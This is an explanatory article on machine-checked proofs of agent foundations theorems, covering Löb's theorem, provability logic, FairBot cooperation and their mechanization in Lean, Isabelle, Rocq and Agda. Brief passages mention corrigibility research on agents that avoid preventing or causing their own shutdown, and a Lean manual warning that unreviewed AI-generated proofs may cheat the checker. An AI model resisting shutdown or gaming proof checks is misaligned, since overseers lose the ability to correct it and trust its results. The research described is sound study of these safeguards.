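# Machine-checked proofs of agent foundations theorems

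## What agent foundations theorems are and what a machine check establishes

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that treats agents as mathematical objects. An agent here is anything that picks actions to pursue a goal. Researchers study how an ideal agent would reason about itself, deal with other agents, build successors, and respond to people who want to change it or switch it off. Their results are theorems. Computers have now checked, line by line, proofs of some of these theorems and of much of the logic they rely on.

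Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that justified confidence in a system smarter than its designers requires a formal account of the problem the system is meant to solve, as well as testing. In chess, for example, it would be hard to justify trust in any heuristic before understanding game trees and backtracking. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. Traditional models put the agent outside its environment, with a complete picture of it, but a real agent is part of the world it models and so has to reason about itself as one more physical system.

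Most of the theorems belong to one of five families.

- *Self-reference and cooperation.* Programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that they won't. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the best-known examples, starting at a MIRI workshop in April 2013.
- *Self-trust.* An agent that builds a smarter successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to vouch for the successor's reasoning in general. The obvious argument runs: it reasons the way I do, and I reason soundly. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in formal logic this sort of argument leads to inconsistency.
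- *Logical uncertainty.* You may know exactly which Rube Goldberg machine sits inside a box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Theorems in this family concern probabilities for mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. The best known describes logical induction, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains as a market in sentences: prices move as new theorems arrive, and no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.
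- *Preferences.* The classic result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's: an agent whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.
- *Correction and shutdown.* The shutdown problem asks for preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, without any incentive to cause or prevent the press. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves guarantees of this kind for a one-round "off-switch game", then bounds the chance of a violation for agents that create further agents.

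Agent foundations work is nearly all mathematics. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says he has never felt the need for an experiment, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. A commenter on the essay objects that without experiments nothing connects the mathematics to real systems, and that humans and current AI models are available to test it on. A machine check establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything anyone will ever build, so it doesn't bear on this dispute.

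### How a proof assistant checks a theorem

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. Much of the recent work uses Lean. By the timeline of Broekhoff (2025), Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, came out officially in 2023. Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), *Lean*:

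```lean
theorem conj_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The theorem is that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the natural numbers as its type, and a proof of a proposition has that proposition as its type. So the statement `q ∧ p` is a type, and proving it means constructing a term of that type, here the second line.

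The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, works out what type the term has. The hypothesis `h` has type `p ∧ q`, so `h.left` is a proof of p and `h.right` is a proof of q. `And.intro` takes two proofs and returns a proof of their conjunction, in the order given. `And.intro h.right h.left` therefore has type `q ∧ p`, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. `And.intro h.left h.right` would have type `p ∧ q`, and Lean would report a mismatch. "For all" and "if … then" work the same way. A proof of "if A then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

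People seldom write long proofs as terms by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that build the term, and now often language models. These sources can be unreliable because the kernel checks the resulting term. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, and other programmers have written independent programs that can check the same proof.

An author can postpone a proof by writing `sorry` in its place. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and other theorems can then use it. This helps in planning a large project but can mislead readers of the finished one. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. Readers can find these gaps with the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom the proof uses, directly or through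 other theorems. Any `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, an axiom from which one can prove anything.

For `conj_swap` the report comes back empty. Most serious mathematics in Lean relies on some of three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation. This is how one builds the integers out of pairs of natural numbers.
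- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a type has at least one element, one gets an element, with no indication of which.

*Axioms*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the Lean manual, gives the example of double negation, the theorem that "not not P" equals P. Lean's axiom report for this theorem lists all three standard axioms. Any other name in such a report is an assumption that somebody has added, and the proof establishes the theorem only if that assumption is true.

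A clean axiom report does not show whether a theorem's hypotheses can ever hold. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), the Lean users' forum, Yakov Pechersky proved that 3 = 4 from the hypothesis that 1 = 2, and the report listed no axioms. This is correct behaviour, since the hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement and the conclusion follows from it.

Lean's manual also distinguishes honest mistakes from attempts to cheat, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For that group, it recommends a tool named comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file of theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the other party submits the same theorems with proofs. The tool checks that the statements match, including every definition they use, and that the proofs rely only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks that several independently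 written kernels accept the proofs. A person still has to read the trusted file and judge whether the statements express what was intended.

Lean proofs can build on Mathlib, the language's shared library. By Freer and Subramanian's count, it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. Mathlib still has large gaps, and projects at the frontier routinely build missing theory before they can state the theorem they want to prove. A Lean proof of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences ran to over 43,000 lines, mostly because Mathlib lacked the measure theory it needed.

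Work on agent foundations and its logic also uses five other systems. Isabelle/HOL, from Cambridge and Munich, uses classical higher-order logic and has strong automation and a large archive of proofs. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, comes from France and uses a type theory close to Lean's. Agda, developed mainly in Gothenburg, is a programming language with types expressive enough to state theorems, and its users mostly write proof terms directly. HOL4 descends from the HOL system that Mike Gordon built at Cambridge in the 1980s, and researchers use it heavily to verify hardware and software. HOL Light is John Harrison's simplified relative of HOL4, with a kernel of only a few hundred lines. Isabelle and the two HOL systems normally don't store proof terms. Only their kernels can create an object of type "theorem", and they do so only by valid inference steps.

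### What arithmetic can express about its own proofs

Many agent foundations theorems concern agents that search for proofs, usually in Peano Arithmetic (PA). PA is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction for every property its language can express. PA has no vocabulary for formulas or proofs, so Gödel gave every formula a code number. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it gets a number too. Checking whether the number m codes a PA proof of the formula with number n is a mechanical calculation, and PA can express any such calculation as a statement about numbers.

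For each sentence φ there is therefore an arithmetical sentence □φ (read "box φ") expressing that some number codes a PA proof of φ. The claim that PA proves φ, usually written PA ⊢ φ, is a claim about PA, whereas □φ is a sentence in the language of PA and can appear as a line in a PA proof. □φ is true of the ordinary natural numbers exactly when PA proves φ. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves "if □φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

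Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, warn against confusing three statements, which they give for proofs of limited length. Without the limit, the statements are "PA does not prove φ", "PA proves not-φ" and "PA proves not-□φ", where □φ means that φ has a proof in PA. If PA is consistent and φ is 0 = 1, the first two are true and the third is false. PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The same holds for every other sentence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that even one sentence is unprovable would show that PA is consistent. An agent that relies on PA can therefore learn that a proof exists by finding it, but can never learn from PA that a sentence has no proof.

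In a Lean theorem about provability in PA, Lean is the outer system, PA is an object defined in Lean, and the coded proofs are numbers inside PA. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, reserve "mechanize" for work in the proof assistant, to distinguish it from what logicians traditionally call "formalizing". When the kernel accepts a theorem of the form PA ⊢ φ, it has checked a Lean proof that a PA proof of φ exists, but nobody need have written out the PA proof itself.

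### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

The standard test case for agents of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs Duclaux and colleagues use, the first number going to the row player:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting scores exactly one point more than cooperating, with 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. So two players who each follow their own interest both defect and get 0, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating.

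Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Moshe Tennenholtz. But the cooperation is brittle. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a stray comment in one copy's code would end it.

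FairBot looks at behaviour instead. It cooperates if and only if it finds a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with it. No opponent can exploit it, provided that what PA proves about the programs is true. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues used Löb's theorem to prove that two copies of FairBot cooperate, which is not obvious because each copy seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. FairBot's search has no limit, so it never ends if no proof exists. Critch's version considers only proofs of length at most k, and □ₖφ means that φ has such a proof.

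### Stating a theorem, checking a proof, finding a proof

Talk of "machine-checked mathematics" runs together three jobs, and agent foundations is not equally far along with all of them.

A machine-checked proof requires stating the theorem in a formal language. *VALG* (2026) describes an AI system for research on machine learning theory in which formal proving begins only after someone has encoded the statement and its assumptions. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), a Lean treatment of the theory of lossy compression, makes the same point about AI proof search. In a settled subject, the encoding is laborious but people know what the formal statement should express, which they often don't for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that a formalization of corrigibility "remains elusive". Later work lists requirements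 in words, for instance that the agent must not seek to press its own shutdown button. Turning "seek" into a formula requires choosing a model of the agent and its environment, and different choices give different theorems.

Another job is to check an existing proof. In Saitou and Noguchi's work on the incompleteness theorems, for example, the proofs largely follow the standard route in the literature, and the effort went into making every step explicit enough for Lean. In autoformalization, a machine does this translation into a formal language. *AIProver* (2026) presents one such system, in which Lean certifies that the output type-checks and a separate judge assesses whether the formal proof follows the strategy of the original.

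The remaining task is to find a proof when nobody has one. A finite calculation can determine whether a given number codes a proof of φ, but no algorithm can determine, for every φ, whether such a number exists. A search for a proof of a particular theorem can still succeed, and AI systems now do much of this searching. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements of their development, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which builds on Vanessa Kosoy's work on sequence prediction, AI agents found the constructions and proofs as well as writing the Lean code, while the author chose the questions and checked the main formal definitions and statements. Some results that the paper cites from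 elsewhere enter the Lean code as hypotheses. The axiom report does not list these, so a reader has to look for them in the theorem statements.

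## Löb's theorem in Isabelle, Rocq, Agda and Lean

Gödel built his incompleteness theorems on a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, which PA can neither prove nor refute. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that PA proves H ↔ □H. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does, and his argument proves a more general result. Let T be PA or another theory that can express facts about its own proofs.

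- *Löb's theorem.* If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.
- *Formalized Löb's theorem.* T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The formalized version packs the same implication into a single sentence that T proves.

Since T ⊢ □H → H, Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ H, which answers Henkin's question. Two FairBots with unlimited proof search cooperate for the same reason. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the sentence "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability.

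If everything T proves is true, then □φ → φ is true for every φ, but that doesn't make it provable in T. The theorem looks wrong at first to a reader who misses this distinction.

### The derivation from D1, D2 and D3

Löb's proof uses three facts about the box, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

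The proof of Löb's theorem also needs self-reference, which comes from the diagonal lemma. The lemma is that for every formula θ(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that T ⊢ G ↔ θ(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G. To build G, let s(n) be the code of the formula obtained by replacing the variable in formula number n with the numeral for n. Let D(x) be θ(s(x)), and let G be D(⌜D⌝). Then G amounts to θ(s(⌜D⌝)), and s(⌜D⌝) is the code of D(⌜D⌝), which is G. PA has no symbol for s, so the real formula has to describe s using addition and multiplication.

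For Löb's theorem, G is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) introduces it through Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" apparently lets one prove that Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it can't define truth for its own sentences, but it can define provability. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument shows that T proves φ whenever T proves □φ → φ.

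The full derivation below is close to the one that *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) takes from a textbook by Peter Smith. It begins by assuming T ⊢ □φ → φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ↔ (□G → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(G → (□G → φ)) | D1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □G → □(□G → φ) | D2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □(□G → φ) → (□□G → □φ) | D2 |
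| 5 | □G → (□□G → □φ) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □G → □□G | D3 |
| 7 | □G → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □G → φ | line 7 and the assumption |
| 9 | G | line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 10 | □G | D1 and line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The proof first uses the assumption at line 8, so line 7 holds for every φ and can be used to prove the formalized version of Löb's theorem. By line 7, T proves (□φ → φ) → (□G → φ), so by line 1 it also proves (□φ → φ) → G. D1 and D2 then give □(□φ → φ) → □G, and applying line 7 again gives □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

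Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "T is consistent". If T proves that sentence, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥, so a consistent T can't prove its own consistency. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) makes the same substitution in the formalized version of Löb's theorem, which yields □¬□⊥ → □⊥ as a theorem of T. It then interprets □φ as "φ is true in every model of a certain kind" and recovers incompleteness theorems by Steel and by Lutz and Walsh as variants.

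That reading works because the eleven-line derivation doesn't depend on the box meaning provability. Bailitis points out that even a predicate that holds of every number satisfies D1 to D3. So a machine check of the derivation establishes a fact about any box that satisfies these conditions. A theorem about proofs in PA also requires defining the box in arithmetic and proving that it satisfies them.

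### Why D3 is the hard part

The defining formula must do more than hold of the right sentences, as Bailitis shows with a trick due to Andrzej Mostowski. The trick takes a correct formula for "w codes a proof of x" and adds the clause "and x is not the code of ⊥". If T is consistent, ⊥ has no proof, so the new formula holds of exactly the same pairs of numbers as the old one. But T can prove that ⊥ has no proof in the new sense, because the added clause rules it out. The second incompleteness theorem fails for this predicate because D2 fails: given proofs of φ → ⊥ and φ, T can't derive that ⊥ has a proof in the new sense.

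Saitou and Noguchi checked a related case in Lean, using Rosser's provability predicate. Under this predicate, roughly, a proof of φ counts only if no proof of not-φ has a smaller code. T proves that ⊥ is unprovable in this sense too.

The three conditions require progressively more of T. In D1, a proof actually exists and its code is a specific number, so T can reproduce the calculation that checks it. For D2, T has to prove that for any two numbers coding proofs of φ → ψ and of φ, joining the two lists of formulas and adding ψ at the end gives a proof of ψ. D3 formalizes D1 inside T, so T has to prove that whenever some number codes a proof of φ, another number codes a proof that φ is provable.

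The usual proof of D3 first shows that T ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. A Σ₁ sentence asserts that some number has a property that a finite calculation can check. □φ is such a sentence, so D3 is the case where σ is □φ. The natural way to prove the general claim is by induction on how σ is built up, but this induction passes through formulas with free variables, and the claim as stated is false for those.

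The box of the formula x = y, for example, holds only if T proves "x = y" with x and y as free variables, which amounts to proving that all numbers are equal. The useful version is that if x equals y, then T proves the equation between their numerals, such as 7 = 7. T therefore needs a quotation function, which turns a number into the code of its numeral, and many lemmas about how quotation interacts with substitution.

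Lawrence Paulson was the first to verify all this in a proof assistant, and he found the published accounts unreliable on exactly this point. Bailitis reports that Paulson called a crucial part of George Boolos's treatment "quite wrong" and the one he was following "at best ambiguous".

The first incompleteness theorem needs much less. Saitou and Noguchi's general version uses the diagonal lemma, D1 and a converse of D1 (if T proves □φ, then T proves φ). Natarajan Shankar had a machine-checked proof of the first theorem in 1986, and Russell O'Connor and John Harrison published others in the 2000s. Paulson produced the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem in 2013.

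### Agda: quotation as a primitive

Gross's code repository *lob* contains two developments of Löb's theorem. One is axiomatic and follows *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong. The other is the beginning of a proof based on a well-typed quine (a program that outputs its own source code), which Gross started with Benja Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop on decision theory in June 2015. The Agda paper with Jack Gallagher, which Gross dates to March 2016 in *Drafts*, completes a proof based on this idea.

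In this setting, □X is the type of syntax trees of programs of type X. Proofs are programs, so an element of □X is a coded proof of X. A function from □X to X is an interpreter, which takes the code of a program and returns the program's result. By Löb's theorem, a language in which every program terminates cannot have a general interpreter written in the language itself.

Gross and colleagues give three versions. The shortest, at twelve lines, defines a tiny language in which Löb's theorem is a primitive rule, and interprets that language in Agda. They note that this shows that adding the theorem as a rule can't cause a contradiction unless Agda is already inconsistent, but doesn't prove the theorem itself. The same goes for richer languages, as long as one can interpret each rule without knowing the full list of rules.

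The next version, of about a hundred lines, drops that rule and assumes quines instead. Quoting a finished program corresponds to D1 in the standard proof, applying a quoted function to a quoted argument corresponds to D2, and adding a second layer of quotation to something already quoted corresponds to D3. The quine replaces the diagonal lemma. D3 takes only one line here because quotation is a built-in operation. In arithmetic, quotation has to be constructed, which is the difficulty described above.

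The last version builds the quine from quotation alone. The obvious construction requires an infinite type, because the quine contains a template with a hole, the thing that fills the hole is itself a template with a hole, and so on. Gross and colleagues avoid this by packing the template and a description of its hole into one type that hides the details. They still assume quotation, and leave open the task of defining it within the type theory.

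The same paper contains an early mechanization of FairBot. It defines a type of bots, which are programs that read each other's source code, and proves that one bot always cooperates and another always defects. It leaves the general proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise, but an appendix proves this in a simpler setting without a general type of bots.

### Isabelle and Rocq: assumed conditions and constructed ones

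Popescu and Traytel (2026), in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, fix as little as possible instead of using a concrete construction. Their Isabelle development takes formulas, terms, substitution and the coding as parameters that must meet explicit requirements. One requirement is that some formula represents the self-substitution function s from the diagonal lemma. They also use separate provability relations for the theory under study and for a basic theory contained in it.

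From these assumptions they derive both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. This shows which assumptions each result uses. For instance, the harder half of Gödel's first theorem needs coded proofs, but the second theorem doesn't. They also mechanized Robert Jeroslow's variant of the second theorem, which doesn't need D2 but requires a different consistency sentence. Bailitis notes that Jeroslow thought his method too weak to yield Löb's theorem.

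An abstract development of this kind could be vacuous if nothing met its requirements, so Popescu and Traytel instantiated theirs twice, building on Paulson's work. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, they explain that this also improved Paulson's result, since one of the resulting proofs of the second incompleteness theorem doesn't use the meaning of the formulas.

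Paulson's own proof is about the theory of hereditarily finite (HF) sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite. This theory is as strong as PA. Paulson (2013) explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that he chose it because sets can represent the structure of a formula quite directly. He therefore never had to formalize multiplication inside the theory, or the prime numbers that traditional codings use.

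Paulson (2021), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, considers using sets instead of numbers beneficial overall but reports that it causes some technical problems. Quotation, for example, is awkward because the set {a, b} can be written with its members in either order, whereas a number has one standard numeral.

With Paulson's predicate in place, Löb's theorem was cheap. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, states it like this:

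```isabelle
theorem Loeb:
  assumes "ground_fm α" "{} ⊢ PfP «α» IMP α"
  shows "{} ⊢ α"
```

Here `PfP` is Paulson's provability predicate, `«α»` is the code of α, and `ground_fm α` means that α has no free variables. The empty braces mean that the derivation uses no assumptions beyond the axioms of HF. The file is about 100 lines long, with 60 for the proof and 40 for lemmas. D3 is a lemma with a one-line proof that cites a result Paulson had already proved.

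Bailitis had been looking for an easier way to do the construction itself in Rocq, and he used Church's thesis as an axiom. In this form, the thesis is that every function on the natural numbers definable in Rocq's type theory is represented by some formula of arithmetic. The axiom is consistent with the type theory and saves a great deal of coding. With it he proved the diagonal lemma, Tarski's theorem and the first incompleteness theorem, and obtained a predicate satisfying D1.

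It does not prove Löb's theorem. The axiom only supplies a formula that behaves correctly on each particular number. For the function that adds one, it guarantees that PA proves the formula relates 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on for each numeral, but not that PA proves the single statement that the formula relates x to x + 1 for every x. The coded proofs in D2 and D3 are unknown numbers, so proving those conditions requires the general statement.

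He then tried defining a provability predicate by hand. To avoid coding lists as numbers, he added list operations and their axioms to the language of arithmetic, and defined a proof as a list of formulas. He proved D2 and then derived D1 from it. The proof of D2 took about 400 lines because he had to derive even basic facts, such as x + y = y + x, inside the formal calculus, along with many facts about lists. D3 was beyond the scope of the project, and *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, June 2025) still listed it as future work. The Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore assumes all three conditions.

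| Development | Theory | D1 and D2 | D3 | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, Agda (quine version) | a small type theory | primitive rules | primitive rule | assumed, as a quine |
| Popescu and Traytel, Isabelle | any that meets the requirements | D1 assumed or derived from other assumptions, D2 assumed | assumed | derived from representability of substitution |
| Bailitis, Rocq (Löb's theorem) | first-order arithmetic | assumed | assumed | derived from Church's thesis |
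| Bailitis, Rocq (hand-made predicate) | arithmetic with added list operations | proved | open | not proved for this theory |
| Bailitis on Paulson, Isabelle | hereditarily finite sets | proved | proved | proved |
| Saitou and Noguchi, Lean | IΣ₁ and its extensions, including PA | proved | proved | proved |

Agent foundations papers mostly concern PA. HF and PA are equally strong, but a checked theorem about HF becomes a checked theorem about PA only once somebody mechanizes the translation between them. The Lean development makes this translation unnecessary.

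### Lean: a provability predicate inside arithmetic

Saitou and Noguchi's library, Foundation, separates the short argument from the long construction. The short argument lives in an abstract structure, which in simplified form looks like this:

```lean
structure Provability (T₀ T) where
  prov : Semisentence L₀ 1
  D1 : T ⊢ σ → T₀ ⊢ prov(⌜σ⌝)
```

The Lean structure's first field, `prov`, is a formula with one free variable, and its second is a proof that the formula satisfies D1. T is the theory whose proofs the formula describes. T₀ proves facts about those proofs and can be much weaker than T. The structure doesn't require D2 or D3, which are defined as separate properties of a predicate, so Rosser's predicate also fits it. The diagonal lemma is another separate property, but of a theory. Lean checks both versions of Löb's theorem assuming all of these properties, and the formalized version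 is already provable in T₀.

The remaining step is to produce an actual formula of arithmetic with these properties. Saitou and Noguchi use IΣ₁ as the base theory. It consists of some basic facts about addition, multiplication and order, plus induction for Σ₁ formulas only, whereas PA has induction for all formulas. A weaker base makes the theorem stronger, because the result covers every Δ₁-definable theory that extends the base. A theory is Δ₁-definable if its axioms can be recognized within arithmetic by a finite calculation.

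#### Working in models

The direct approach would be to write derivations in IΣ₁, as Bailitis did for his extended arithmetic. For the second incompleteness theorem, this soon requires handling three nested formal systems, which Saitou and Noguchi call "hardly practical".

They reason about models instead. A model of IΣ₁ is any structure in which its axioms are true. The natural numbers are one, and others have extra, infinitely large elements. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, a sentence that is true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. So to show that IΣ₁ proves a sentence, they fix an arbitrary model V and argue in Lean that it is true there. Inside V, they can use x + y = y + x directly, and an argument can look much like ordinary mathematics.

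V still satisfies induction only for Σ₁ formulas, so every use of induction needs a check that the property has a simple enough definition. Lean's proof-search tactic Aesop does most of these checks automatically.

#### Coding formulas and proofs

Numbers can stand for finite sets if x counts as a member of y when the x-th binary digit of y is 1, starting from digit 0 on the right. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so it stands for the set {0, 2, 3}. This encoding in effect rebuilds Paulson's starting point inside arithmetic. The language of arithmetic has no exponentiation, so Saitou and Noguchi first had to mechanize a known but intricate result that a simple formula can define the powers of two and that a weak theory can prove their basic properties.

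A formula is either atomic or built from simpler formulas, as "p and q" is built from p and q. Let Φ be the operation that takes a collection C of codes and returns the codes of all atomic formulas and of all formulas that can be built in one step from those with codes in C. The collection of all formula codes is a fixed point of Φ, meaning that applying Φ leaves it unchanged. The collections of term codes and proof codes are also fixed points, each of a different operation.

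In set theory the Knaster–Tarski theorem supplies such fixed points. Saitou and Noguchi prove a version that works inside any model of IΣ₁, on three conditions:

- *Definability.* Membership in Φ(C), for C a finite coded set, has a Δ₁ definition.
- *Monotonicity.* A larger C gives a larger Φ(C).
- *Finiteness.* If x is in Φ(C), then members of C below some bound already put it there.

The resulting fixed point has a Σ₁ definition. For syntax, the parts of an expression always have smaller codes than the whole, so the fixed point is also Δ₁ and supports proof by induction on the structure of expressions. This theorem removes the need for separate encodings of terms, formulas and proofs.

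The Lean code splits the construction into an explicit formula, called a `Blueprint`, and its interpretation in a model, called a `Construction`. The formula must be explicit because the second incompleteness theorem is about one particular sentence, "T is consistent", which must be the same sentence in every model.

#### The finished theorem

"Some number codes a proof of x" is now a Σ₁ formula, which serves as the provability predicate. Saitou and Noguchi obtain D3 as described earlier, by showing in V that every true Σ₁ sentence is provable and applying this to □φ. The proof of the diagonal lemma follows the recipe with s and D. Together with the abstract structure, these results give Löb's theorem for every Δ₁-definable theory that extends IΣ₁. Lean also has proofs that PA is such a theory and that it is consistent, so neither Löb's theorem nor the second incompleteness theorem is vacuous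 for PA, the case that matters most here.

According to the project's history, the first sorry-free versions of both incompleteness theorems date from 4 September 2024, about two weeks after Bailitis submitted his thesis. The authors wrote those proofs without AI-generated code. To their knowledge, they were the first to mechanize the incompleteness theorems fully within arithmetic. They have since used the same library for Solovay's theorem, which connects arithmetic to the modal logic GL.

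If a program can list T's axioms but T is not Δ₁-definable, the checked version of the second incompleteness theorem concerns the consistency of an equivalent theory with rearranged axioms, not of T itself. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet mechanized the proof inside T that the two theories prove the same sentences. This gap does not affect PA, which is Δ₁-definable.

For agents with limited time, using models has a more serious drawback. The completeness theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but doesn't show how long it is. The bounded version of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* depends on proof length, since it has to track how much longer a proof gets each time the theory codes it. Saitou and Noguchi have made a start on proof size by checking that, for extremely fast-growing functions f and any number e, T can prove some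 sentence whose every proof in T has a code of at least f(e).

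## Provability logic, modal fixed points and the agents they describe

The derivation of Löb's theorem needs a few facts about the box, but it doesn't depend on what the sentences under the box are about. Provability logic studies the box without regard to the content of those sentences. Its main system, GL (for Gödel and Löb), has letters p, q and so on that stand for sentences, the usual connectives, ⊥ and the box, but no numbers and no quantifiers. A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no program can do for PA. GL formulas can describe the choices of FairBot and its relatives, so one can calculate which of them cooperate.

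### Axioms and models

The axioms of GL are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of these forms:

- **K.** □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- **4.** □A → □□A
- **Löb.** □(□A → A) → □A

The two rules are modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) and necessitation (from A, infer □A). In arithmetic, necessitation corresponds to D1, K to D2, 4 to D3, and the Löb axiom to the formalized version of Löb's theorem. Axiom 4 is redundant, since one can derive it by applying the Löb axiom to A ∧ □A. Saitou and Noguchi keep it as an axiom in Lean because they consider the derivation a "tedious puzzle".

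A Kripke model for GL consists of a finite set of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds are visible from which, and a choice of which letters are true at each world. Visibility is transitive (if y is visible from x and z is visible from y, then z is visible from x) and irreflexive (no world is visible from itself). Connectives work as usual at each world, and □A is true at a world when A is true at every world visible from it.

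These conditions exclude loops, so every path ends at a world from which nothing is visible. At such a world, □A is true for every A, including ⊥, so □⊥ → ⊥ is false. This is the modal counterpart of PA's inability to prove its own consistency.

The Löb axiom is true everywhere in these models. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at a world w but □A is false there. Then A is false at some world visible from w. A walk from that world to further visible worlds where A is false, continued for as long as possible, ends at some world x. A is true at every world visible from x, so □A is true at x. By transitivity x is visible from w, so □A → A is also true at x. Then A is true at x, which contradicts the choice of x as a world where A is false. In an infinite model the walk might never end, and the axiom could fail.

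Krister Segerberg proved the converse, that GL proves every formula true at all worlds of all these models. A formula that GL doesn't prove therefore fails at some world of a finite model.

Formulas without letters, such as □□⊥, are especially easy to handle. Define the rank of a world as the length of the longest path that starts there. The worlds visible from a world of rank n have exactly the ranks below n, so the truth value of a formula without letters depends only on the rank. A single row of worlds 0, 1, 2, … is therefore enough, with m visible from n when m is less than n. If □ⁿ stands for n consecutive boxes, then □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds below n.

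### What proof assistants have checked about GL

Segerberg's result was first mechanized in HOL Light. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2022) describes that proof and a prover built on it.

The standard completeness proof for modal logics builds one large model out of all maximal consistent sets of formulas. This doesn't work for GL. An example is the infinite list ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), …, where ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A. A finite model can satisfy any finite part of the list, but the whole list requires an endless path, which GL's models don't allow. Maggesi and Perini Brogi instead adapt a proof by George Boolos that uses only the subformulas of the formula in question, which keeps the model finite. Textbooks just sketch many of the derivations inside GL that this proof needs, so Maggesi and Perini Brogi had to carry them out in HOL Light.

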